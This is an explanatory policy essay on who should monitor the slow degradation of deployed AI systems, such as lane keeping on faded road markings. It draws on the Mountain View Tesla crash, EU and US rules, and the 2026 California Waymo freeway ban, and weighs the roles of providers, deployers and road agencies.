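On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steering. Where an exit lane split off to the left, the car steered into the gore, the off-limits wedge of pavement between the highway and the exit lane. It sped up from 62 to about 71 mph and struck the end of the concrete barrier beyond the gore, killing the driver.

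The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in 2020 that the line between the car's lane and the gore had faded, and that the line on the far side of the gore was clearer. Autopilot probably lost the faded line and followed the clearer one. The driver had already told his wife that the car steered towards that barrier, and its records showed that he had corrected similar movements at the same place on two earlier trips.

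The end of the barrier had a crash cushion, a metal device that crumples to absorb an impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days before the Tesla crash. The California Highway Patrol responded to the earlier crash but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state transport department that maintains the freeway, and nobody had repaired the cushion when the Tesla hit it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had worked.

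In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB found that Autopilot steered into the gore because of its own limitations, and that the driver did not react, probably because a phone game distracted him and he relied too much on the system. Tesla's weak monitoring of the driver's attention contributed. The Highway Patrol's failure to report the damaged cushion, and systemic delays in Caltrans's repairs, made the injuries worse. The statement does not mention the faded line. In effect, the NTSB treated the car's trouble with the line as a fault of the car, and blamed Caltrans only for the cushion.

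No party had all the relevant information. The driver knew that the car pulled left at that spot, and the car's records confirmed it. The Highway Patrol knew about the cushion. Caltrans was responsible for both the line and the cushion, but had no channel for learning about a car's odd steering. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla and other makers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's position was that the driver, who has to supervise the system, decides where to use it. That leaves the decision to the person who knows least about what the software can handle. The driver's family sued, and Tesla settled in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury decided how much blame Tesla bore.

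### What the law asks of providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit monitoring duties. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI that helps to manage road traffic or gas supply. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this monitoring as everything a provider does to review experience from use and identify any need for corrective action. The duty suits slow decline because it applies even when no accident has occurred.

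Article 26 gives deployers a narrower task. They must monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative for its purpose. If they suspect that the system has become a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. A hospital that buys a new scanner controls its input data, so the article comes close to requiring deployers to watch for drift, but it sets no interval or threshold. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. A deployer that keeps them for only six months cannot compare this June with last June, which is the simplest way to distinguish gradual degradation from seasonal change.

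Neither article has much practical effect yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027.

| System | When the monitoring duties start |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as managing road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
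| High-risk systems already in use by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Cars and machinery | Outside these duties |

Article 72 belongs to a chapter that the postponement does not name, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it probably binds nobody for now, because it covers only high-risk systems and the articles that define them do not apply yet. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start. The original Act had set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template.

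The exemption for older systems matters most for slow decline. Only a significant change in design ends the exemption, so a system can stay exempt for years while its sensors age and its surroundings wear out. The exemption could even discourage repairs if regulators treated retraining on recent data as a significant design change, because a provider could then avoid the full duties by letting its model decline.

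Cars are outside both articles because the Act leaves them to vehicle law, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group. The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component, excluding AI used solely for quality control or convenience unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A gas classifier that grades coffee would therefore be exempt, while one that triggers a leak alarm could still be high-risk.

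Europe's cars follow UN vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways without constant supervision. Makers must provide evidence that wear and ageing will not bring the sensors below their minimum performance during the system's lifetime. Few rules address ageing so directly, but makers provide this evidence when they apply for approval, and it covers the sensors, not the road. They must also monitor safety-relevant incidents in the field and report critical ones. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires monitoring and regular reports for systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Both regulations focus their monitoring on safety-critical events, which a slow decline may not cause until late.

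Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to arrange to monitor the general performance of authorised self-driving vehicles, compare it with a set of safety principles, and publish a report every year. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. A public monitor has less reason than a company to overlook bad news. But "general performance" suggests an average, which can hide a large decline on a few worn roads. The Act also doesn't cover lane keeping assist.

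The California DMV's 2026 *Order to Adopt*, which ended disengagement reports, also requires makers of driverless cars to certify that they have processes for continually updating their maps as the physical environment and infrastructure change. Makers must consider reliable public information where appropriate. This is the closest any of these rules comes to addressing worn surroundings, but updating a map does little about a faded line, because the line's position hasn't changed.

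For cars sold to the public, the maker must also explain how the system behaves when sensor damage degrades its performance, and how the owner can fix it. If a validated update is available, the maker must prevent the system from operating on public roads until the car has the update. These rules help with a cracked lens or outdated software, but neither requires anyone to check whether a lens has slowly clouded over.

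Makers also need a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and the California DMV expects them to refine it throughout the system's life. The safety case could include evidence about wear, though the DMV deliberately does not prescribe one standard. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, reports that a maker must apply to modify its permit after any of seven kinds of change, such as to the level of automation or the days of operation. The maker itself makes all of these changes, so road wear alone would not trigger a new application.

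Under US medical device rules, specific events also trigger the duty to report. A manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must also report such deaths and serious injuries. But suppose a model that reads scans misses 5% of tumours in its first year and 7% in its fourth. Nobody can tell which of the missed tumours the model would have caught in its first year, so no single case looks like a malfunction.

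The FDA can order some manufacturers to study a device after its release. Its draft guidance from January 2025 also encourages makers of AI devices to plan performance monitoring, but guidance is not binding. The FDA makes repairs easier by letting a maker get advance approval for a plan of later changes, such as retraining, and then carry them out without a new application. The European exemption for unchanged systems may discourage such repairs.

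### What US law asks of road agencies

The Federal Highway Administration's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2022) sets the first national minimum for the retroreflectivity of road markings, 30 years after Congress asked for one. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, agencies must use a method designed to keep lines at or above 50 mcd/m²/lx in dry conditions. Where the limit is 70 mph or more, the rule recommends 100 but does not require it. The rule took effect on 6 September 2022 and gave agencies four years to put a method in place.

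The deadline applies only to the method, and the rule sets no date by which agencies must replace lines that fail. An agency can comply without measuring anything, for example by inspecting lines at night by eye or repainting whole areas on a schedule. It also complies if lines fall below 50 because of snowploughs, equipment breakdowns, contracting problems or "isolated locations of abnormal degradation", as long as it takes reasonable steps to restore them. Agencies need some leeway because nobody can keep every metre of paint above a limit at all times, but a car can lose its lane at an isolated location as easily as anywhere else.

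The rule leaves out much of what matters to lane keeping:

- Agencies may exclude roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day, roads with enough street lighting, and the dotted lines that guide traffic through junctions and interchanges.
- The rule does not apply to arrows, pedestrian crossings, or the chevrons and diagonal stripes that fill a gore.
- It sets no minimum for wet roads or for contrast by day.

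Many of the excluded markings are at ramps and merges, where Wang and colleagues saw cars mistake one line for another. The rule also covers only night-time visibility. The speed limit at the site of the Mountain View crash was 65 mph, so today's rule would require a retroreflectivity of at least 50 mcd/m²/lx there. But the crash happened at about 9:30 in the morning, so the faded line could have met that standard and still been hard for a camera to see.

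The minimum is based on the needs of human drivers, whose average age in the underlying research was 62. The Federal Highway Administration expects better markings to help cameras too, and may revise the levels when there is more definitive research on machine vision. One county asked whether the standard measurement, which imitates a driver's view of a line 30 metres ahead, suits cameras, but the agency did not settle the question.

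The level was a compromise between cost and visibility. A 2010 proposal would have required 250 on some fast two-lane roads, which state agencies called infeasible. A trade association later asked for 175 on roads with limits above 35 mph. The example line that starts at 300 would reach 175 after 14 months and 50 after 47, so a limit of 175 would require repainting more than three times as often. The agency estimated that the final rule would cost $16.17 million in the first year and $29.07 million a year after that, and calculated that it would pay for itself if it saved three lives a year. About 10,000 people a year die in crashes on dark, unlit roads in the US.

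Outsiders cannot easily tell how many agencies met the September 2026 deadline, because the rule does not require agencies to publish their methods or readings. The Federal Highway Administration wrote in 2022 that current levels of retroreflectivity were not well known. In its cost estimate, it assumed that all state agencies and most local ones would replace deficient lines.

The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act requires a country that allows real-world tests of AI in products such as cars to ensure that the bodies managing its infrastructure cooperate with the regulators and remove practical obstacles. This rule covers only tests, so it does not require a road agency to tell anyone when road markings wear out years later.

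### A sudden change on the same highway

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The closure was near Burlingame, about 20 miles north of the Tesla crash. Six days later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways.

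The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the incidents near the US 101 closure involved no injuries or collisions. The company also stopped using freeways in its other markets, and had now halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

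The DMV could act quickly for reasons that rarely apply to slow decline. A car inside a construction closure is clearly in the wrong place, and the mistake has a date and a location. Waymo is both the provider and the deployer, so the DMV did not have to decide which of two companies was at fault. It also did not have to establish who had set up the closure or whether anyone had warned Waymo. Waymo needs a state permit, which the DMV can change.

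None of this holds for a family car with lane keeping assist on a road whose markings are fading. The car may wander on one trip in fifty, then on one in twenty. The driver corrects it and reports nothing. The maker needs no operating permit for the system, so the state has none to suspend, and the risk doesn't become imminent on any particular day. A regulator could treat a rising rate of small errors as a hazard, but only if somebody reported the rate.

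The Waymo case also falls short as a model of early detection, because the incursions had recurred after the earlier fixes and the DMV restricted the service only after several incidents. Quick enforcement limits the harm from visible problems, but measurements are still needed to reveal problems that people can't see.

### Who monitors? An open question in 2026

Who should monitor deployed AI is also unsettled outside transport. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among the open questions. Participants in its workshops asked who should do the monitoring, who is responsible for fixing any problems found, and how to reduce the burden on end users. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

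The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two people sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into themes. The reported total attendance is more than 250, but the report's counts for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. The hosts did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and chat logs.

This method can show that informed people still disagree or feel unsure about the question, but not how many of them do, because the researchers did not run a survey. The report also concentrates on generative AI such as chatbots. The choice of participants may matter even more. At the largest workshop, participants identified themselves as hosts of models and computing, deployers, outside evaluators or academics. The federal staff at another workshop came from eight departments and agencies, not including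 the Department of Transportation. No category represented the owners of the surroundings in which AI systems work. If road agencies had attended, the list of open questions might have included who tells them what the cameras need.

The report is more useful on why organisations avoid monitoring. Participants mentioned its cost, the pressure to move quickly, and a "lack of incentives to report incidents". One doubted that outsiders could trust companies to monitor their own compliance. Another said nobody will pay for monitoring unless customers want it, and customers may see little reason to pay extra to detect degradation that takes years to appear.

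### The case for the provider

The provider of a lane-keeping system can usually see decline before anyone else, because it has its test results and release history and can collect the cars' detection grades. It can also act on every car at once by changing the software or switching the function off in certain conditions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When the software or the camera fails, the provider is nearly always that party.

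The main objection to holding makers liable is that they do not control the road. If they had to pay for every failure on worn paint, they might respond by excluding worn roads from the operational design domain. A maker could then blame the driver for using the system there, as Tesla's answer to the NTSB did in effect. A rule could prevent this by requiring the car to detect when it has left its domain. California already requires makers to certify that their driverless cars cannot operate in autonomous mode outside their stated domain. No such certificate covers lane keeping assist, and a car can apply a wear limit only if its maker has defined one and the car can measure the wear.

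A provider also has a reason not to monitor closely, since evidence of decline can lead to recalls and lawsuits. A duty to monitor therefore needs an outside check, such as an audit or a requirement to publish failure rates by road condition.

### The case for the deployer

A deployer can act on local problems faster than its supplier can. A taxi company can take its cars off a bad road the same evening, while its supplier might need weeks to release an update. The deployer also knows about changes that no outsider would notice, such as a new scanner, a new route or a new group of patients.

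But many deployers lack the staff, labels and model access that monitoring requires. A small clinic that buys a diagnostic model sees too few cases to detect a small rise in errors, which the provider could detect by pooling data from a hundred clinics. A family car has no deployer. Giving the duty to the driver would repeat the arrangement that failed at Mountain View, where the driver had noticed the problem but kept using the system.

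### The case for the infrastructure owner

The road agency is the only party that can repair the paint, and one repair helps every car and human driver on the road. The agency also knows in advance when a lane will move, which no drift detector can infer from images that haven't changed yet. If each car maker surveyed the roads separately, together they would pay several times for the same information.

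An agency can't know what each camera needs, and the Connecticut cars performed very differently on the same worn paint. If an agency painted for the worst of them, it would spend public money to make up for one maker's weak software, and if it painted for the best, the other cars would have trouble reading the lines. A common standard would help, but it would have to set a level that cars must be able to handle as well as one that roads must meet. The current US rule sets a level only for roads.

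Detecting degradation is much easier when one organisation owns the environment and also uses the system. A chemical plant owns its gas sensors, controls what they are exposed to and runs the software that reads them, so a single manager can inspect and recalibrate the sensors and retrain the software. A hospital has only part of this control. It owns its scanners and knows when they change, but its model usually comes from an outside company, which knows how sensitive the model is to a new scanner.

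### Why splitting the cost can leave nobody watching

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fading lane marking will cause crashes that cost $100,000 unless somebody notices it, and that a thorough inspection costs $60,000. The inspection is worth the money, but if courts split the loss equally between the car maker and the road agency, each saves only $50,000 by inspecting, so neither does. If either one bore the whole loss, it would inspect.

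Making one party bear the whole loss creates a different problem when one party must detect the wear and another must repair it. Suppose the car maker can detect the wear from its fleet's data for $10,000, and only the agency can repaint the line, for $40,000. If the maker bears the whole loss, it has a reason to detect the wear, but the agency saves nothing by repainting. If the agency bears the loss, it would repaint if it knew about the wear, but the maker has no reason to tell it. The two could make a deal, but a maker would need one with each of thousands of agencies.

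The better solution is a separate duty for each step. If the maker is liable for failing to report and the agency for failing to repaint after a report, the maker spends $10,000 to avoid a loss of $100,000, and the agency spends $40,000 to avoid the same loss. This works only if the duties are precise enough for a court to see who failed. A duty to "monitor the system" is too vague, but a duty to report, within 30 days, any road section where detection confidence has fallen by a fifth in a year is precise enough.

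An agency that accepts a stream of reports from car makers can also take on more legal risk than one that never asks for them. In California, for example, a public body is generally liable for a dangerous road condition that its own staff did not create only if it had notice of the condition in time to act. Agencies also raised concerns about liability during work on the retroreflectivity rule. A law could reduce the problem by giving an agency a fixed period to respond, during which a report alone would not make it liable.

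### What shared data could and could not fix

Much of the missing information already exists, so sharing it is the cheapest improvement. Car makers could tell road agencies where their cameras perform poorly, and agencies could publish repainting dates, roadworks and retroreflectivity readings in a common format.

Some of this sharing has started, mostly from makers to authorities. Before a driverless service begins in California, its maker must send local authorities a list of the public roads it will use. The rule also requires the maker to consider public information about changes to the roads, but it doesn't require the authorities to supply any. Britain's 2024 Act goes further by letting ministers require traffic authorities to provide data on traffic regulation, such as speed limits and closures. That data would help with a sudden closure like the one near Burlingame, but it wouldn't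 reveal worn paint.

Shared data would improve only the reporting step. Suppose the police report road damage in 80% of cases, the agency schedules a timely repair in 80% of those, and the crew finishes on time in 80% of the scheduled repairs. The repair then happens on time in 51% of cases. If cars also report half of all damage, independently of the police, the agency hears about 90% of it, but timely repairs rise only to 58%. At Mountain View, a second report might have reached Caltrans in time, but given the systemic delays the NTSB found, the repair might still have come too late.

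The possible savings from free car data are also modest. The Federal Highway Administration expects its rule to cost $29.07 million a year, of which only $3.44 million pays for assessing and managing the markings. The other 88% pays for new paint. But the data could also help agencies spend the paint budget where cameras and drivers need it most.

Car makers have reasons not to share their detection data. The data show where a maker's system is weak, and sharing them helps rivals, who benefit from the repainted road without having reported anything. The reports would also contain the movements of individual drivers unless the maker removed them. Requiring all makers to report would deal with the rivalry, and reporting by road section instead of by trip would deal with most of the privacy problem. Even then, data from different makers would not be comparable until each had calibrated its cameras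 on the same measured sites.

On balance, the provider should be responsible for detecting decline, because only it can compare the same system across places and years. The deployer should be responsible for restricting use, and the infrastructure owner should have to publish changes and answer reports by a deadline. A family car has no deployer, so the provider would also have to restrict use. This arrangement is weakest when software support ends, because a car can outlast its maker's updates by ten years or more while the roads keep wearing, and by then nobody may be reading its data. The provider's duty should therefore last as long as the function works. A maker that no longer wants to monitor an old lane-keeping system could switch it off, but would have to tell the owners why.
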